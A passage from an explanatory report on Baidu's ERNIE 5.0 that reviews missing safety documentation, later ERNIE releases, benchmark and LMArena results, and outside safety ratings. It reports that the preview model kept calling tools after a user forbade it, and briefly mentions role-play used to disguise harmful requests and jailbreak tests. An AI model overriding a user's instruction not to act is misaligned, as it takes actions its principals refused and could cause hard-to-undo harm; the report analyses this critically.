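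The omissions are most serious for generated media. AdvBench, as VoiceBench uses it, covers spoken requests and scores only the text of the reply. Baidu publishes no safety results for harmful pictures or video uploaded by users, or for the images, video or speech that ERNIE generates. Its tests of generated images and video measure visual quality and how well the output matches the prompt. Baidu notes that its visual tokenizer reproduces human faces and written text faithfully. This is useful for ordinary pictures, but it also makes fake photographs and forged documents more convincing.

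Speech raises a similar problem. Baidu controls how a generated voice sounds by giving the model a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents a particular voice. Baidu doesn't say whether users can create an embedding from a recording they choose. If they can, they could imitate a real person, and Baidu describes no check that the speaker has agreed. It doesn't mention watermarks either, although China's labelling rules require a hidden mark in the files. Baidu's public services may well have such protections, because developers often add them outside the model.

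Baidu also gives no safety results for the smaller models that elastic training produces. None of the seven tests it ran on them measures refusals, and a good average score doesn't guarantee that the models still refuse harmful requests. The version that uses a quarter of the usual experts per token most clearly needs a separate safety test. Baidu reduced the number of experts after training had finished, so the model would have to refuse harmful requests with far fewer experts than it used when it learned to do so. The need is less clear for the version with fewer parameters, which went through its own post-training.

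The word "alignment" appears many times in the text, but seldom in the sense used in AI safety, where it means getting a model to act on the values or intentions that people want it to have. Baidu mostly uses it for matching one thing to another. "Cross-modal alignment" links a picture or sound to the words that describe it, and "semantic alignment" in a generated video means that the video fits the prompt. Baidu's statement that instruction tuning "primarily refines reasoning and alignment behaviors" is ambiguous, but it appears in a discussion of image tests. Baidu also doesn't describe the work of the outside experts whom it credited in January with improving the model's "alignment of values".

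### Whether the missing information is elsewhere

Some of these gaps come with the format, since readers don't expect a technical report to contain everything in a system card. But the report doesn't refer readers to a system card for ERNIE 5.0, which weakens this defence.

Baidu may also not have described its safety training because that training had not changed. It writes that ERNIE 5.0 followed "the same post-training pipeline as ERNIE 4.5", the previous generation, and then discusses only the new problems it had to solve. Refusal training could be among the parts it carried over and saw no need to describe again.

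*ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B-PT*, the model card published with the weights of an earlier text model with 300 billion parameters, lists the post-training methods as supervised fine-tuning followed by either direct preference optimisation or a Baidu method called unified preference optimisation. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same question to train the model to favour the one that people or another model preferred. Developers can use this to teach refusals by marking a refusal as the better answer to a harmful request. The card doesn't describe Baidu's preferences and has no safety section. Its closest equivalent is a suggested prompt for web searches, which instructs the model to rely on authoritative sources and to state when they don't contain the answer.

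Any safety training carried over from ERNIE 4.5 would cover only part of what ERNIE 5.0 can do. The ERNIE 4.5 card describes models that take in text and images and reply in text, so Baidu would have needed new safety measures for the speech, images and video that ERNIE 5.0 generates.

Baidu probably did more safety work than it has described. The model declined 516 of 520 requests in stock phrases that it must have learned somewhere, and the technical report doesn't explain where. The lack of an explanation is therefore only weak evidence that Baidu didn't do the work. Baidu may also have unpublished test results from its regulatory filing.

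Companies also describe safety work in annual reports, sustainability reports and public pledges. Such documents could show that Baidu has an AI safety policy or team. They would fill the gaps listed here only if they included results for ERNIE 5.0, because a promise about all of a company's models doesn't show how one of them behaves.

### Later ERNIE releases

Baidu made the smaller ERNIE 5.1 from ERNIE 5.0. Its release in May 2026 was an opportunity to explain how refusals survive when a model shrinks, but the training details in the press don't cover this. CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6%* (2026) describes several stages of reinforcement learning aimed at stability and good performance on complex tasks. According to The Decoder, Baidu added the last stage, which covers open-ended conversation and creative writing, because models that learn by imitating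 other models tend to give answers that are too polished and too alike.

The Decoder also reports that ERNIE 5.1 was due to appear on more than ten creative platforms, including a role-playing service called Isekai Zero. Users often disguise harmful requests as role-play by asking a character to explain something the model would otherwise refuse to explain. For this product, refusing such requests in the middle of a story therefore matters more than refusing the plain requests in AdvBench.

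In November, Baidu began releasing weights for the next generation of ERNIE. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), which announces a 280-billion-parameter language model, has sections on architecture, pre-training, evaluation and how to run the model, but none on safety. Baidu released the weights from the end of pre-training, "before any mid- or post-training", so that other developers could choose their own methods. Those developers would also have to do any refusal training, which normally comes after pre-training.

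The first post-trained version followed within a week. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reports that Baidu offered it through Qianfan from 11 November. Baidu released the weights on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Users can therefore train this model to stop refusing, and can run it without any filters Baidu places on its own services.

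Researchers can give the same harmful requests, plain and disguised, to the base model and the post-trained version and see what changed. They could also test whether Baidu's newer base model refuses almost everything too, and whether that depends on the prompt. The results wouldn't apply directly to ERNIE 5.0, a different and much larger model, but they could show which explanation of its base model's score is most plausible.

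## How outsiders judged the model and its documentation

### Journalists and investors

At first, journalists had little besides Baidu's claims by which to judge ERNIE 5.0. VentureBeat wrote in November that independent verification was pending, and The Decoder noted in January that Baidu had not published the model's weights or a technical report.

The February report answered the complaint about documentation and supplied the scores Baidu had withheld in November. But Baidu ran the tests itself and did not release the weights, so VentureBeat's point about independent checks still held. Researchers elsewhere can use Baidu's description to try elastic training on their own models, but they can't repeat the experiments on ERNIE 5.0.

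Neither article discusses safety. Both appeared before the technical report, so they cannot show how readers judged its two brief mentions of safety.

*Baidu's Multimodal Bids* gave the preview its harshest review, saying the long-awaited model "appears to fall short of expectations". ERNIE 5.0 matched the best models on some visual tasks but trailed the leaders on public rankings, and Google and OpenAI had already replaced the models Baidu compared it with. The newsletter did see promise in training on all four media together, which could simplify systems that now join separate components.

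Investors were also unenthusiastic at first. RTTNews' *Baidu Unveils ERNIE 5.0* reported that the shares were down 1.78% in Nasdaq trading on the day of the preview. At the full release, The Stack reported that they had reached a four-year high, adding about $1.67 billion to Baidu's market value.

### The tool-calling bug

A developer who posts on X as Lisan al Gaib thought the preview's benchmark scores "looked insane" and tried it soon after launch. According to VentureBeat, the model kept calling tools while generating SVG images, even after the developer told it not to. An SVG is a picture written as code that describes shapes, so a language model can produce one without other software.

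ERNIE was able to call a tool, but it failed to follow instructions and called one after the user had told it not to. This wastes time in a chatbot, but it would matter more in an agent with access to someone's email or bank account, where the forbidden action could be hard to undo.

The developer suggested that reinforcement learning had damaged the model, or that something was wrong with the chat platform or its system prompt, the instructions a company places before each conversation. The first explanation is plausible because a model rewarded for solving problems with tools can learn to use them when it shouldn't. That habit would be in the weights and could appear in any product built on them, whereas Baidu could fix a bad system prompt by rewriting it.

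Baidu's support account for developers replied within hours. It called the problem a "known bug" that certain syntax could consistently trigger, suggested rewording the prompt and promised a fix. The reply suggests that Baidu already knew of the fault, although its press release had listed instruction following and tool use among the model's strengths. It doesn't settle which explanation was right.

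One developer's experience can't show how common the bug was. Baidu used the word "consistently" for what happened once a user had hit the wrong syntax, and nobody reported how many users did. To measure the bug's frequency, a tester would have to give the model many ordinary requests that forbid tools and count how often it used them anyway.

### Votes on LMArena

LMArena is a public website that ranks models by people's preferences. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena then calculates the scores that best fit all the votes. Only the gap between two scores matters, and it translates into an expected share of wins, leaving out ties:

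P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400))

Here S_A and S_B are the scores of models A and B. If A leads by 20 points, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.05)), or about 53%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. Voters can therefore barely distinguish models that are several places apart in the ranking.

ERNIE-5.0-0110, the version on the site just before the full release, scored 1,460 points on 15 January 2026. The Decoder reported that this put it eighth overall and first among Chinese models, ahead of Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7. It was level with GPT-5.1 (High) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

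The text-tuned variant, Preview 1022, had ranked higher before the November launch. Aigazine's *ERNIE 5.0 Preview climbs to No. 2 on LMArena leaderboard* reported a tie for second place, with 1,432 points from 2,132 votes. The margin of error was 13 points either way, wide enough to cover several ranks. This may be why *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* had ERNIE 5.0 behind Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking on the same site within weeks, though the newsletter could also have meant the general preview. By January ERNIE had 28 more points but ranked six places lower, presumably because competitors had released better models.

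A high LMArena rank doesn't mean that a model is usually right. ERNIE came second in LMArena's mathematics category, behind GPT-5.2 (High), but last of five models on HMMT, the harder of the two mathematics contests in Baidu's own table. Visitors to LMArena probably ask easier questions than contest setters do, and when both models answer correctly, voters choose the clearer or more attractive explanation.

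The votes are even less useful as a measure of safety. Someone who asks for something harmful may well prefer the model that helps, so a sensible refusal can lower a model's score. The January ranking also covered only text, not the pictures, video and speech that ERNIE can generate.

Baidu's next model, ERNIE 5.1, has since superseded these results. Codersera's *Baidu ERNIE 5.1* reports that it ranked fourth on LMArena's web search leaderboard in May 2026, with 1,223 points, behind two versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 Search. That score isn't comparable with ERNIE 5.0's 1,460 because it comes from different votes on a different task.

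### Independent benchmark scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, offers a better check on Baidu's figures. It tested the reasoning version of the November preview, not the January release. Its *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* lists this version as accepting text, images and video but producing only text.

Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*, which reproduces the company's data as of 26 March 2026, gives the model 29.1 on the Intelligence Index, ranking it 170th of 523 models. The score is probably from version 4.0 of the index, which averaged ten tests. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led that version with 51, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49. If the scores are from the same version, the preview was much further behind the leaders than its LMArena ranking suggested.

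Results on individual tests can be compared more directly with the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*. The right-hand column uses the rounded figures in Opper's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*, because Dataconomy misprints several percentages, including a GPQA score of "777%".

| Test | Baidu's score for ERNIE 5.0 | Independent score for the November preview |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.80 | 83 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 86.36 | 78 |
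| HLE | 25.81 | 13 |
| AIME 2025 | 89.06 | 85 |
| LiveCodeBench | 76.21 | 81 |

The scores are close on MMLU-Pro, but Baidu's is about twice as high on HLE. Baidu may have improved the model between November and February. The two testers may also have used different prompts, questions or graders, which would help explain why the older version did better on LiveCodeBench. Only tests of the same version under the same conditions could separate these causes, so the independent results neither confirm nor refute Baidu's table.

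Outside tests qualify Baidu's claim that ERNIE 5.0 leads in following instructions. The preview scored 41.4% on IFBench, which sets unusual rules for the form of an answer, whereas Baidu reported 85.56 and first place on Multi-IF. IFBench is designed to be hard, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a lead on one such test may not carry over to less familiar instructions. The preview scored 83.9% on a simulated customer-service task that requires tools, so its tool use was not generally broken.

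Its worst result was 6.7% on LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. Baidu advertised a limit of 128,000 tokens per request, but the model may reason poorly over long documents even when it can accept them. Requests that failed to run could also explain a score that low.

The preview was also wordy, producing 40 million tokens during the index tests, nearly five times the median for reasoning models at similar prices. At Baidu's launch price, that output would cost $136. ERNIE therefore costs more to use than its low price per token suggests.

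Opper also lists an index score of 14.3, labelled "previous version". Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from time to time, so the gap between 14.3 and 29.1 doesn't mean that the model got worse. For the current version, 5.0, the Japanese edition of Artificial Analysis' page shows no score and lists the preview as having no public API, which would let other software use the model. Baidu may have withdrawn the preview after the full release. Without an API, outsiders can't easily run the thousands of prompts that a benchmark or a safety test needs.

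### Safety ratings and tests

The best-known safety rating of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), does not cover Baidu. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, included three Chinese developers: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu AI).

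The Future of Life Institute chose mainly companies that have released the most capable models, or did so earlier and still invest heavily in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It judged capability by LMArena's ranking of 11 April 2026, almost three months after ERNIE's eighth place. DeepSeek was outside the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition. Baidu could not be kept in the same way, because it was not among the eight companies in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) either. Since the institute selected companies on these grounds, Baidu's absence is not a judgement of its safety.

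The grades for the other Chinese companies suggest how Baidu might have fared. All three got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities and outside testing. They did better on current harms, which includes how models behave on safety benchmarks, with a C- for Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai and a D- for DeepSeek. ERNIE 5.0 looks similar on paper, with a high refusal score but no account of tests for dangerous capabilities. The institute acknowledges that it relies on company disclosures and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, which shows that Chinese developers can publish such findings.

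A second rating covers only openness. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 major companies and scored 13, and Baidu was not among those scored. They collected the information themselves for six of the 13, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, so a company could be scored without submitting its own report. They had finished scoring by October 2025, so they could not have considered ERNIE 5.0, which launched in November, even if they had scored Baidu.

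Their criteria are still useful for judging Baidu's documentation. Ten of the 100 concern risks and the measures against them. One of these is met if the developer tested a model's risks before release and published the results with the release. Baidu would probably fail it, because it published the refusal scores thirteen days after the full release. It would be more likely to meet the criterion for a detailed description of the architecture. A low overall score would not have been unusual, since the average was 40 out of 100, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba together averaged 30. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

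Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, tests the models themselves. Its monitoring platform's first report covers the third quarter of 2025, before the ERNIE 5.0 preview. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the results for models from 15 developers on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It mentions several Chinese model families but not ERNIE.

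Those results show how much a refusal rate depends on the test. AdvBench was easy for every model in Baidu's table. SOSBench-Bio, a set of harmful biology requests, was harder: only 15% of the models Concordia tested refused more than 80% of the requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On StrongReject, which measured resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak, 40% scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Baidu and Concordia tested only some of the same models, but the difference is large enough that ERNIE's 99.23% is a poor basis for predicting its results on harder tests.

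Concordia also found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, which is a reason not to take ERNIE 5.0's reasoning scores as a sign of better safeguards.

Concordia AI announced further results in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Neither headline names the developers involved, and it is unclear whether Concordia has tested ERNIE 5.0.
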